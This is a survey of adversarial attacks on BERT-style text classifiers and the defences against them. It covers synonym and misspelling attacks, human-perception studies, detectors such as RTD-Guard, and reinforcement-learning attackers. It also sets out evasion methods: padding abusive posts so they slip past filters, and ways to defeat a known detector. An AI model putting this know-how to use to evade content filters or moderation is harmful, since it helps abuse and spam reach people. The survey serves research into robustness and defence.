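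Library versions of an attack can differ more substantially from the original of the same name. TextAttack's BAE replaces words but omits the insertions that made the original strongest. Its BERT-Attack now tries 8 candidates by default instead of 48 to keep running times manageable, according to the TextAttack documentation. The original attack combines candidates for each fragment of a rare word, so a word split into three fragments has 110,592 (48³) combinations with 48 candidates, compared with 512 with 8. TextAttack's TextBugger ranks every word and omits the original's sentence filter, so its query counts are a poor guide to how many queries the original needs on long documents.

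## 2019 to 2026: Whether altered texts keep their meaning, and how classifiers are defended

An attack's success rate also includes texts whose meaning has changed so much that the classifier's new label is correct. Most attack papers checked for this with a few readers or an automatic similarity score. Two later studies ran more careful tests with readers and found that many apparent successes did not preserve the original meaning. Defences that stop misspellings often do nothing against synonyms, and vice versa.

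### TextFooler under stricter limits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed judges original texts beside versions altered by TextFooler or the genetic attack, and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues avoided that question because people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning.

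They set 4, or "agree", as the lowest acceptable average score. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. TextFooler turned one review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges also told real film reviews from TextFooler's versions 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

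Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98, choosing these thresholds based on human ratings. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that LanguageTool flags as adding a grammatical error. The table shows success rates against BERT. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI.

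| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without the word limit | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | – | – |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on more than half of the texts in every dataset, even with the strict sentence limit and the grammar check. A more thorough search did not make up for having fewer substitute words to choose from. On short film reviews, the genetic algorithm raised TFAdjusted's success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while the average number of queries rose from 27 to 4,432.

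These results don't prove that BERT withstands nearly all harmless changes, because a threshold of 0.9 also excludes many good synonyms and the attack could not rephrase a sentence. In one of the remaining successes, BERT changed its label from negative to positive when "film" became "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". But most of TextFooler's original successes depended on substitutes that readers would not accept as equivalent.

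### What 378 readers noticed

That survey had only ten participants and covered two attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a survey of 378 adults about nine attacks that replace words. Of the participants, 178 came through university networks and sites such as LinkedIn, and the rest through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All the texts were film or business reviews of up to 50 words, and every altered text had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

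Each participant first judged five altered and five original texts, never seeing two versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words. Finally, they compared those four with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each kept its original meaning.

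| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
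| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers mislabelled 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks probably added about 17 percentage points. The damage varied greatly between attacks. Readers did little better than chance on texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which both take their words from masked language models. TextFooler's texts nearly always kept their sentiment, but their meaning score was only 2.47 out of 4. A review can therefore remain recognizably positive while its details change.

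The figures for suspicion probably overstate what people would notice in ordinary reading. The questionnaire began by explaining what a computer-altered text was, so participants were looking for alterations. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so heavily altered texts may have been more common in the study than in the attacks' usual output. Readers grew more suspicious as the share of changed words rose, but their accuracy on the labels did not depend on that share, so the finding about labels is less sensitive to the choice of texts.

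The study also suggests that automatic grammar checks miss errors. Readers who compared the original and altered texts saw new errors in 40.6% of the altered ones, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. LanguageTool found no new errors in TFAdjusted's texts, but a reader might still have found some.

Misspellings change meaning much less. Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 film reviews in which a misspelling had fooled the classifier. The readers identified the correct sentiment in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. TextBugger's larger reader study had found a similarly small difference.

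### When an attacker only needs to be understood

Many attackers don't need to hide their changes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that someone posting abuse wants to get past a filter and have the target understand the message. Odd spelling prevents neither. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Morris and colleagues give the example of a pirated PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't care.

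By this standard, many synonym attacks fail for a different reason: they destroy the message. In an obscene post about a toaster, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic". Chen and colleagues built a simpler attack, ROCKET, from tricks that people use on social media. It adds distracting words to the text (for abusive posts, "peace" repeated 180 times), then inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes random characters until the label changes.

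Chen and colleagues tested ROCKET and five published attacks on BERT classifiers for ten security datasets, including spam, abuse and fake reviews. The attacks had access only to the predicted label. Annotators then rated, from 0 to 2, how much of the harmful meaning survived. In abusive posts, ROCKET scored 1.98, compared with 1.45 for DeepWordBug at its milder setting, 0.94 for PWWS and 0.35 for BERT-Attack. On a collection of tweets, ROCKET flipped 72.4% of labels with an average of 18.5 queries.

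Text altered by that attack is easy to read but also easy to detect. The attack added over 1,000 characters to tweets that averaged about 14 words, and a platform could look for long runs of one repeated word. None of the attacks did well on spam. ROCKET succeeded on 1.1% and 6.5% of the texts in two email collections, and the published attacks never exceeded 2.2%.

The argument fits harassment, hate speech and messages between people who both want to evade a filter. It fits phishing, fake reviews and false news less well, because readers must also believe the text. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they look natural, but consider this less important than getting past the filter and keeping the message. Researchers still use their benchmark. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for instance, tests its attack on four of the benchmark's five kinds of task.

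### Recognizing words before classifying them

Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural network to restore misspelled words before classification, using film reviews with artificial misspellings. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, so "great" and "graet" produce the same input. For other misspellings, it uses the remaining letters and the surrounding words.

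The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs the unknown token for anything it can't identify. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling such a word: passing it to the classifier unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or using a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews when an attacker could change one or two characters. It also includes results for two kinds of retraining and an ordinary spelling corrector.

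| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Retraining on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

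The most accurate recognizer was not the best defence. The second network cut the share of wrongly recognized words to 6.9%, compared with 10.6% for the neutral word, but left the attacker more distinct inputs to test. If ten misspellings all become "a", the attacker has one option instead of ten. Pruthi and colleagues measured this as sensitivity, the number of distinct inputs the classifier can receive divided by the number of misspellings tried. For BERT and other models that read parts of words, sensitivity was 14.7% with the second network and 11.3% with the neutral word.

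Using the neutral word can lower accuracy when the text contains names. In a test where BERT judged whether the sentences in each of 200 pairs had the same meaning, its accuracy without an attack fell from 89.0% to 84.0%. The recognizer had altered some correctly spelled names.

The tests changed only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and did not cover the inserted spaces that worked so well for TextBugger against Amazon and Microsoft. Synonyms are a more basic gap, because a recognizer is designed to correct misspellings and synonyms are spelled correctly. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) instead trains a model to rewrite the whole text, aiming to undo an attack's changes and not just preserve the meaning.

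### Giving similar words the same code

A recognizer can predict the wrong word, and an attacker can search for misspellings that cause this. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced RobEn, which replaces words with codes instead of predicting the intended word. It sorts the 100,000 most common English words into groups and gives each group one code. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, and the classifier receives only the codes. If "great" and all its misspellings share a code, misspelling "great" has no effect on the classifier.

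Different words can share a misspelling. "Aut" could be a slip for "at" or "aunt", so a complete guarantee would require one code for both. "Aunt" also shares misspellings with other words, so the groups grow until the classifier can no longer tell many common words apart. Jones and colleagues built one version that always merges words with a shared misspelling and another that gives up some protection to keep common words separate.

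They tested both on six language tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection. The attacker could make one edit to the inner letters of every word, which gives the sentence "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million possible versions. Trying them all on an ordinary BERT model is impractical, so they used a limited search, which can only overestimate the model's accuracy under attack. With RobEn, nearly all sentences have few enough possible code sequences to check every one.

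| BERT with | No attack | Limited search | Every misspelling checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Training on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Pruthi and colleagues' word recognition | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| RobEn, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, common words kept separate | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Word recognition did much worse here than in its original test because the attacker could misspell every word instead of one or two. RobEn's accuracy was only about five points lower under the worst possible misspellings than on normal text. On film reviews alone, it was 80.7% accurate with a misspelling allowed in every word, compared with 75% for word recognition after a single edit in the original test.

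The defense lowers accuracy on ordinary text by about ten percentage points, whether or not anyone attacks. On MNLI, where a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. A service that rarely faces attacks might reasonably choose not to use the defense.

The guarantee covers only the permitted edits, so two changes to the same word, or a change to its first letter, could still produce a different code. Jones and colleagues say that the method extends easily to synonyms, but their experiments cover only misspellings. If "funny" and "comical" shared a code in the toy classifier, PWWS could not change the output by swapping them. If "laughable" also shared that code, the classifier could no longer use these words to distinguish praise from ridicule.

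### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training, which researchers had already tried against DeepWordBug, TextBugger and PWWS, adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training data. Pruthi and colleagues alternated between attacking BERT and retraining it until accuracy under attack stopped improving. Accuracy after one edit rose by only about one point, and accuracy after two edits fell. The model had learned the misspellings in its training data but still failed on new ones.

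Morris and colleagues also found that adversarial training gave little protection against synonym attacks. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film reviews, and TFAdjusted produced 825 from the same reviews. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT for ten passes, using five random starts. When they ran the attacks again, they found no significant change in robustness. The TextFooler examples also lowered accuracy on normal text. This may be because many of them no longer fit their original labels, so the model was trained on mislabelled text.

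These results contradict Jin and colleagues' report that training on TextFooler's examples made models more robust. Later researchers also trained classifiers on examples generated by attacks that use reinforcement learning.

A white-box alternative alters the model's numerical input during training instead of generating new texts. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a method that shifts this input in the direction that most increases the model's loss. Jones and colleagues point out that the strongest method of this kind doesn't work for misspellings against BERT, because one changed letter can split a word into a different number of fragments, so the old input can't be shifted continuously into the new one.

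Adversarial training helps mainly when the defender knows which attack to expect. It gives no guarantee against an attack that draws substitutes from a different source or searches the same ones more thoroughly.

### Proving that no listed substitute works

Certified training aims for such a guarantee. The defender lists the permitted replacements for each word, and the method calculates a limit on how far any combination of them could move the model's output. If the label would stay correct even at that limit, no attack that uses only the listed replacements can succeed.

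In the toy classifier, suppose that "great" (+1.5) may become "grand" (+1.0), and "funny" (+1.0) may become "comical" (−0.4). For "great film, funny script", the lowest possible sum is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.646, so no allowed substitution can change the positive label. For "great film, funny script, dull ending", the lowest sum is −0.2 and the probability is 0.450, so the classifier can't be certified on that review. The calculation takes the worst value for each word separately, without listing the combinations.

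A neural network does more than add up weights, so the method has to allow for more than the real substitutes. One approach draws a box around the vectors of a word's permitted replacements and calculates bounds on how any point in the box could affect the next layer. Most points in the box are not real words, so the bounds are too loose, and they get looser with each layer. In a deep network, the calculated worst case may flip the label even when no real substitute would. Training can keep the bounds tight in small networks, but Jones and colleagues consider them useless for BERT.

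One certified convolutional network had a reported accuracy of 74.9% on film reviews when an attacker could substitute up to three characters. Its guarantee did not cover inserted or deleted characters. RobEn did better on the same reviews, with 80.7% accuracy against an attacker who could edit every word.

Certification against synonym swaps covers only the substitutes on a given list. A model certified against WordNet substitutes could still fail when an attacker uses substitutes from HowNet or inserts a new word, as BAE and CLARE do. A longer list covers some of these attacks, but it also forces the model to treat more words as interchangeable. If the list allowed "great" to become "decent", a certified model would have to ignore a difference that a reader would notice.

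### Detecting altered texts

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags suspicious texts for rejection or human review. Synonym attacks often choose rare words, so one widely tested method, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes sharply.

Chen and colleagues tested FGWS on texts that had already fooled BERT. On abusive tweets, it detected 89.8% of the texts altered by PWWS and 86.0% of those altered by TextFooler, but only 33.5% of those altered by BERT-Attack. It detected between 1.4% and 12.5% of DeepWordBug's texts, because FGWS can't look up synonyms for a misspelled word. On computer-generated fake reviews, it detected fewer than 8% of the texts altered by PWWS and TextFooler.

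Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for words that don't fit their context, whether or not they are rare. They use ELECTRA, a language model trained on a task much like catching a synonym attack. During its training, a second model replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to tell which ones are replacements. RTD-Guard uses it without further training:

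1. Run ELECTRA on the submitted text x to estimate the probability that each word or fragment is a replacement.
2. Hide the five most suspicious ones behind a mask symbol to get a second text, x′.
3. Query the classifier with both texts. If c is the class it predicts for x, calculate the score S = [P(c | x) − P(c | x′)]².
4. Flag the text if S exceeds 0.09, which means that the probability of c has changed by more than 0.3.

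In one news article, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed its label from Sci/Tech to World, which it gave a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked most of the new words and one word the attack had not changed. The classifier then gave Sci/Tech a probability of 0.96, which left at most 0.04 for World. The score was therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

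The threat model is realistic for a company that buys its classifier. The attacker can query the classifier and see its scores. The defender also has only query access, must use as few queries as possible, and has no adversarial examples to learn from. Zhu and colleagues tested four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted) against BERT on AG's News, IMDB and Yelp. The table gives the range across all 12 tests. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered text higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%.

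| Detector | Needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely GPT-2 finds the text) | No access to the classifier | 62.7–88.6% |
| FGWS | Two or so queries | 70.3–91.0% |
| GradMask | The classifier's gradients | 93.7–98.2% |
| WDR | About one query per word | 95.3–97.5% |
| RTD-Guard | Two queries | 96.5–98.9% |

RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of the 12 tests. It even detected the TFAdjusted texts, which people find harder to recognize as altered. It took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news articles, about four times as long as classifying them without a detector. WDR took 384.1 seconds.

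False alarms could still be a problem. When Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of normal texts were flagged, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of altered ones. If a service received 10,000 texts and 100 of them were altered, at that setting it would catch about 98 of these but also flag 990 normal texts, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. The method also needs a version of ELECTRA for the language of the text. Zhu and colleagues left out misspellings because spelling checkers can often remove them, although Chen and colleagues found that these are the changes abusive users make.

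### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops ready-made attacks may fail once the attacker takes it into account. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) therefore assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, following a long-standing principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. The RobEn experiments meet this standard for misspellings, since they tested the complete system on every permitted version of nearly all sentences.

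Few detectors are tested against attackers who know about them. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) notes that earlier work on text had considered only attackers who were unaware of the detector. The paper's detector makes several copies of a text, replaces random words in each with synonyms, and flags the text if the classifier's combined vote on the copies differs from its label for the original. In a test on AG's News where attacks could target the detector as well as the classifier, this method remained effective. FGWS, a detector that relies on rare words, gave little protection, probably because attackers could avoid such words. The voting method's random choices mean that the same text can produce different results on different tries, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell which changes are helping.

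*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) argues that its detector would also be hard to evade. The detector masks words, fills the gaps with a language model, and compares the classifier's outputs. An attacker would need a text that fools the classifier but is still ordinary by the language model's standards. The defender needs many queries too, about three per word, or 600 for a 200-word review.

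Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against an attacker who knew about it. ELECTRA is free to download, so an attacker could run it locally and discard any substitute it marks as a replacement, without extra queries to the victim model. The attacker could also keep changing words after the label flips. RTD-Guard works partly because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so masking a few words is enough to restore it. If an attack continued until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, masking five of the changed words might barely move the score.

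## 2019 to 2021: Attacks that learn by reinforcement

Greedy, genetic and swarm searches follow fixed rules and retain nothing from earlier attacks, so fooling a spam filter a thousand times doesn't help with the next message. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups used reinforcement learning to train attackers that could discover what works against a victim model and reuse it. These attacks differ in how much they carry over from one text to the next. Zang and colleagues describe theirs as learning from attack history, but its main version starts afresh with every sentence.

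### Policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each possible action.

This suits black-box attacks because the attacker can compute a reward from the victim model's outputs. Policy-gradient methods do need gradients, but only those of the attacker's own policy. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, samples a series of actions, notes the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and updates the policy's parameters θ:

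θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ)

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here π(aₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. The return Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A positive return makes the action more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. The logarithm stops the update from reinforcing actions merely because the policy samples them most often.

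### Choosing words and substitutes

The policy of Zang and colleagues has one set of probabilities for which word to change and another for which substitute to use. The substitutes can come from any source. With access to scores, the attack on a sentence x of m words runs as follows:

1. Give every word the same probability of selection, 1/m. Give each of a word's n substitutes the probability 1/n.
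2. Draw as many different words as the modification limit allows, and draw one substitute for each.
3. Insert the substitutes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and query the victim model after each. Stop if the label flips.
4. Otherwise, calculate a reward for each change, rₜ = P(y | x) − P(y | xₜ), where xₜ is the text after the t-th change.
5. Update both sets of probabilities with REINFORCE, then return to step 2 and the original sentence.

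For a sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each, the policy consists of 20 + 100 = 120 probabilities. Under a 25% limit, each draw changes five words and takes up to five queries. A greedy search first ranks the words by saliency, which takes one query per word. This attack skips that step, but its first draw is pure chance. MedAttacker, a later attack on medical records, uses a modified version of this policy.

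Suppose the attack may change two words of the toy review "great film, funny script, dull ending". It first replaces "great" with "grand", which has a weight of +1.0, and then "script" with "screenplay", which has a weight of 0. The discount is 0.4, as in the experiments.

| Change | Probability of a positive label | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| great → grand | 0.846 → 0.769 | 0.077 | 0.077 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.108 |
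| script → screenplay | 0.769 → 0.769 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The label is still positive, so the draw has failed. The second change had no effect, yet it receives the same reward as the first because the attack compares each altered text with the original. Both returns are positive, so the update makes both changes more likely. If the attack compared each text with the one before it, the returns would be 0.077 and 0.

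Repeated draws partly correct this. If "script" came first, "screenplay" would get a return of 0.031 and "grand" would get 0.077. Averaged over the two orders, the useful change, "grand", gets 0.092 and the useless one, "screenplay", gets 0.054, so the policy gradually favours the useful one. However, the policy gets few updates. In one test, the attack averaged 93 queries per sentence, enough for about 18 updates on a 20-word sentence.

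### Results with scores

Zang and colleagues attacked three large pretrained models: ALBERT on film-review sentences from SST-2 (part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), XLNet on AG's News, and RoBERTa on MNLI. They also attacked Microsoft's sentiment service with SST-2 sentences. Each text had 10 to 100 words, and the attack could change at most 25% of them. The limit was 1,000 queries for the three models and 300 for the service.

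The table shows the average number of queries. Each pair of rows uses the same substitutes, so only the search differs.

| Substitutes | Search | SST-2, ALBERT | AG's News, XLNet | MNLI, RoBERTa | SST-2, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Genetic algorithm | 366 | 640 | 228 | 28 |
| Word vectors | Learned policy | 84 | 78 | 48 | 18 |
| WordNet | PWWS | 101 | 173 | 86 | 100 |
| WordNet | Learned policy | 93 | 153 | 47 | 58 |
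| HowNet | Particle swarm | 178 | 212 | 72 | 65 |
| HowNet | Learned policy | 81 | 93 | 39 | 54 |

The learned policy also had the higher success rate in every comparison. The reduction in queries was largest against the genetic algorithm, which used more than four times as many on SST-2 and eight times as many on AG's News. Compared with PWWS, the policy used only 9% fewer queries on SST-2 and 11% fewer on AG's News.

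PWWS is a greedy search that needs many queries. A search that replaces words in plain saliency order needs fewer and would have been a harder baseline to beat. None of the three baselines worked this way, although TextFooler, which does, was already available.

In the researchers' human evaluation, the learned attack preserved the correct label about as well as the baselines did. This is unsurprising because the attacks chose from the same substitutes, and a better search does not remove poor candidates such as WordNet's "urge" for "recommend".

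### Starting from a stand-in model

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure a fall in probability, so the attack gives every failed change a reward of −1. In the toy example, the returns would be −1.4 for "grand" and −1 for "screenplay", so the update would penalize "grand", the useful change, more simply because it came first. Such rewards can steer the policy away from what it has just tried, but they don't show which changes came close to working.

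Zang and colleagues therefore train a policy in advance by attacking a stand-in BERT classifier whose scores they can see. They replace the separate list of probabilities for each sentence, which would be useless on new sentences, with two components that work on any text. The first is a small neural network that uses BERT's representation of the sentence to estimate which words to change. The second is a set of substitute probabilities for each word in the vocabulary, which applies wherever that word occurs. The policy could learn, for example, that "comical" is a damaging replacement for "funny" in reviews generally.

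The trained policy then becomes the starting point for the attack on the real victim model. This makes the method partly a transfer attack.

For comparison, the researchers gave the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm only a success-or-failure signal. They also tested an older attack that turns a sentence into a vector, adds noise and converts the result back into text. The target in this test was MeaningCloud's service, which classified 72.75% of the SST-2 sentences correctly before any attack.

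| Attack with labels only | SST-2, ALBERT | AG's News, XLNet | MNLI, RoBERTa | SST-2, MeaningCloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to a sentence vector | 261 | 345 | 140 | 250 |
| Genetic algorithm, word vectors | 299 | 557 | 163 | 29 |
| Learned policy, word vectors | 70 | 55 | 50 | 34 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 159 | 117 | 66 | 49 |
| Learned policy, HowNet | 51 | 57 | 28 | 33 |

The learned policy again had the highest success rates, and it needed the fewest queries everywhere except on MeaningCloud, where the genetic algorithm used slightly fewer. These counts exclude queries to the stand-in for the victim model.

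Surprisingly, the genetic algorithm and the swarm used fewer queries with labels alone than with scores in all six comparisons against the three pretrained models, although neither had any advance training. The most likely explanation is that the averages leave out failed attacks. An attack that succeeds only on easy sentences would then have a low average, so a low query count means little without the success rate.

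The researchers also retrained ALBERT on adversarial examples made from its own training sentences. Examples from the learned attack protected the model against later attacks better than examples from the particle swarm attack did, even when the later attack was the particle swarm itself. This result is more encouraging than the tests with TextFooler's examples, which showed no significant gain in robustness, but it covers only one model, one dataset and two attacks.

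### How much history the attack keeps

Zang and colleagues argue that genetic, swarm and greedy searches are inefficient because they cannot learn, whereas their attack stores what it learns from its history in its parameters. When the classifier returns scores, that history covers only the current sentence, because the attack starts each sentence with a new, uniform set of probabilities. A genetic algorithm also uses its earlier queries on a sentence, by keeping texts for the next generation, so the contrast is weaker than Zang and colleagues suggest.

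The researchers tried starting the score-based attack from a pretrained policy, but found the improvement too small to justify the extra time. Only the label-only version reuses parameters from one sentence to the next, and those parameters come from attacks on the stand-in model. A footnote indicates that the attack on the victim model goes back to separate probabilities for each sentence, because updating the shared network every time would be slow. If so, what the attack learns about the victim model from one sentence doesn't help it with the next.

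### ReinforceBug and training across a collection

Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, trained a single policy on a whole collection of texts. Their method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training runs as follows:

1. Mark the parts of each text that the attack must not touch, such as web links, email addresses and, in some collections, names.
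2. Take the most frequent words in the collection. For each, delete it from every text that contains it and average the relative change in the victim model's score. Keep every word whose deletion changes the score.
3. Let the policy choose one of these words, one of 14 kinds of edit, and a replacement.
4. Make that change in every text that contains the word and has not yet fooled the victim model.
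5. Reject altered texts with too many spelling or grammar errors, or with a similarity to the original of 0.6 or less. Query the victim model with the rest.
6. Reward the policy, rule out further changes to that word, and continue until enough texts have succeeded or no words remain.

The edits include misspellings, look-alike characters, synonyms, and swaps such as "eight" for "8" or "Wed" for "Wednesday". Another edit puts a related word beside the original, which turned "my family" into "my family relatives" in one tweet. The trained policies used this edit and synonym replacement most often.

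The reward depends on whether the altered text has succeeded. Before that, it is the relative fall in the score of the true class. For a successful text, it is:

(relative fall in score + similarity) / (spelling error rate + grammar error rate + share of words changed)

If the score falls by 90%, with a similarity of 0.8 and no errors, changing 10% of the words gives a reward of 1.7 / 0.1 = 17. Changing 20% of the words halves the reward to 8.5. This strongly pushes the policy toward making few changes.

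Sabir and colleagues attacked four classifiers, for spam emails, spam tweets, toxic comments and Yelp reviews. They trained the policy on 70% of each test set and tried it on the remaining 30%. The last two columns of the table refer to the texts used in training.

| Texts | Attack | Success, training texts | Success, new texts | Words changed | Links changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | TextBugger | 43.1% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 35.2% |
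| | TextFooler | 22.3% | 21.0% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| | ReinforceBug | 33.2% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Tweets | TextBugger | 66.0% | 64.7% | 24.7% | 97.7% |
| | TextFooler | 12.7% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| | ReinforceBug | 15.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Yelp reviews | TextBugger | 44.9% | 50.4% | 21.9% | 6.3% |
| | TextFooler | 33.8% | 39.3% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| | ReinforceBug | 39.4% | 46.2% | 3.2% | 0% |
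| Toxic comments | TextBugger | 42.1% | 34.0% | 24.8% | 45.1% |
| | TextFooler | 21.0% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| | ReinforceBug | 31.2% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 0% |

ReinforceBug averaged 29.7% on the training texts and 30.2% on new ones, so what it learned carried over within each collection. It took 22% to 47% less time than TextBugger on the new texts, not counting training. However, it was not compared with an untrained policy choosing at random from the same words and edits, so it is unclear how much of the success came from learning and how much from the word list.

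Texts that ReinforceBug altered to fool one model fooled others 46% of the time on average, compared with about 37% for TextFooler and 32% for TextBugger. The first model's confidence in the wrong label was also higher with ReinforceBug, at about 73% on average, compared with 65% for each of the other two. This may be why ReinforceBug's texts transfer better.

### ReinforceBug's case against TextBugger

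The figures on links show a flaw in many attacks. A spam tweet gains the sender nothing if its link no longer works, yet TextBugger and TextFooler changed nearly every link in the tweets. Their success rates therefore include messages that would fail at their purpose. ReinforceBug's 0% comes from a rule, not from anything it learned, and the same rule would work in any other attack.

The criticism of TextBugger's word changes needs more caution. The paper's text gives an average of more than 59%, but the four results in its table average 29.5%. Dividing their sum by two instead of four gives the higher figure. The text also gives TextFooler's figure, 9.09%, as the share of Enron links that TextBugger changed. It puts ReinforceBug's success rate 15 points below TextBugger's and 10 above TextFooler's, but the gaps in the table are 19.3 and 7.3 points.

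Even 29.5% is far above the rates TextBugger's developers reported for film reviews, which averaged at most 8.9%. Different texts and victim models could explain part of the gap. But the altered texts in the ReinforceBug comparison averaged only 59% to 67% similarity to their originals, whereas the published TextBugger algorithm stops an attack when similarity falls to 80% or less. Both studies measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Sabir and colleagues probably ran TextBugger with a looser similarity limit, which would raise both its success rate and the number of words it changed.

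### Generators that write the whole text

The earliest of these learned attackers, from *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019), was a neural network that rewrote a text word by word and, where needed, letter by letter, instead of choosing edits from a list. Vijayaraghavan and Roy first trained it on 5 million pairs of paraphrases with added misspellings, such as "movie was good" and "film is gud". Part of the network also learned to imitate the victim model's predictions, which helped it find the words that influenced them.

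The network then practised against the victim model. For each text it wrote two versions, one by sampling and one by always taking the likeliest next word. The reward combined three measures:

r = (1 − P(y | x′)) + 0.5 × similarity in meaning + 0.25 × similarity in spelling

The training signal was the sampled version's reward minus the other version's. If the sampled version lowers the probability of the true class to 0.45, the other lowers it only to 0.77, and their similarity scores are equal, the difference is +0.32 and the network becomes more likely to write the sampled version. If the sampled version does worse, the network becomes less likely to write it. The other version's reward serves as a baseline. Without it, training would reward every choice that scores above zero, as the REINFORCE update did with "screenplay".

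The accuracy of two convolutional networks changed as follows.

| Attack | IMDB, word-level | AG's News, character-level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 18.5% | 24.8% |

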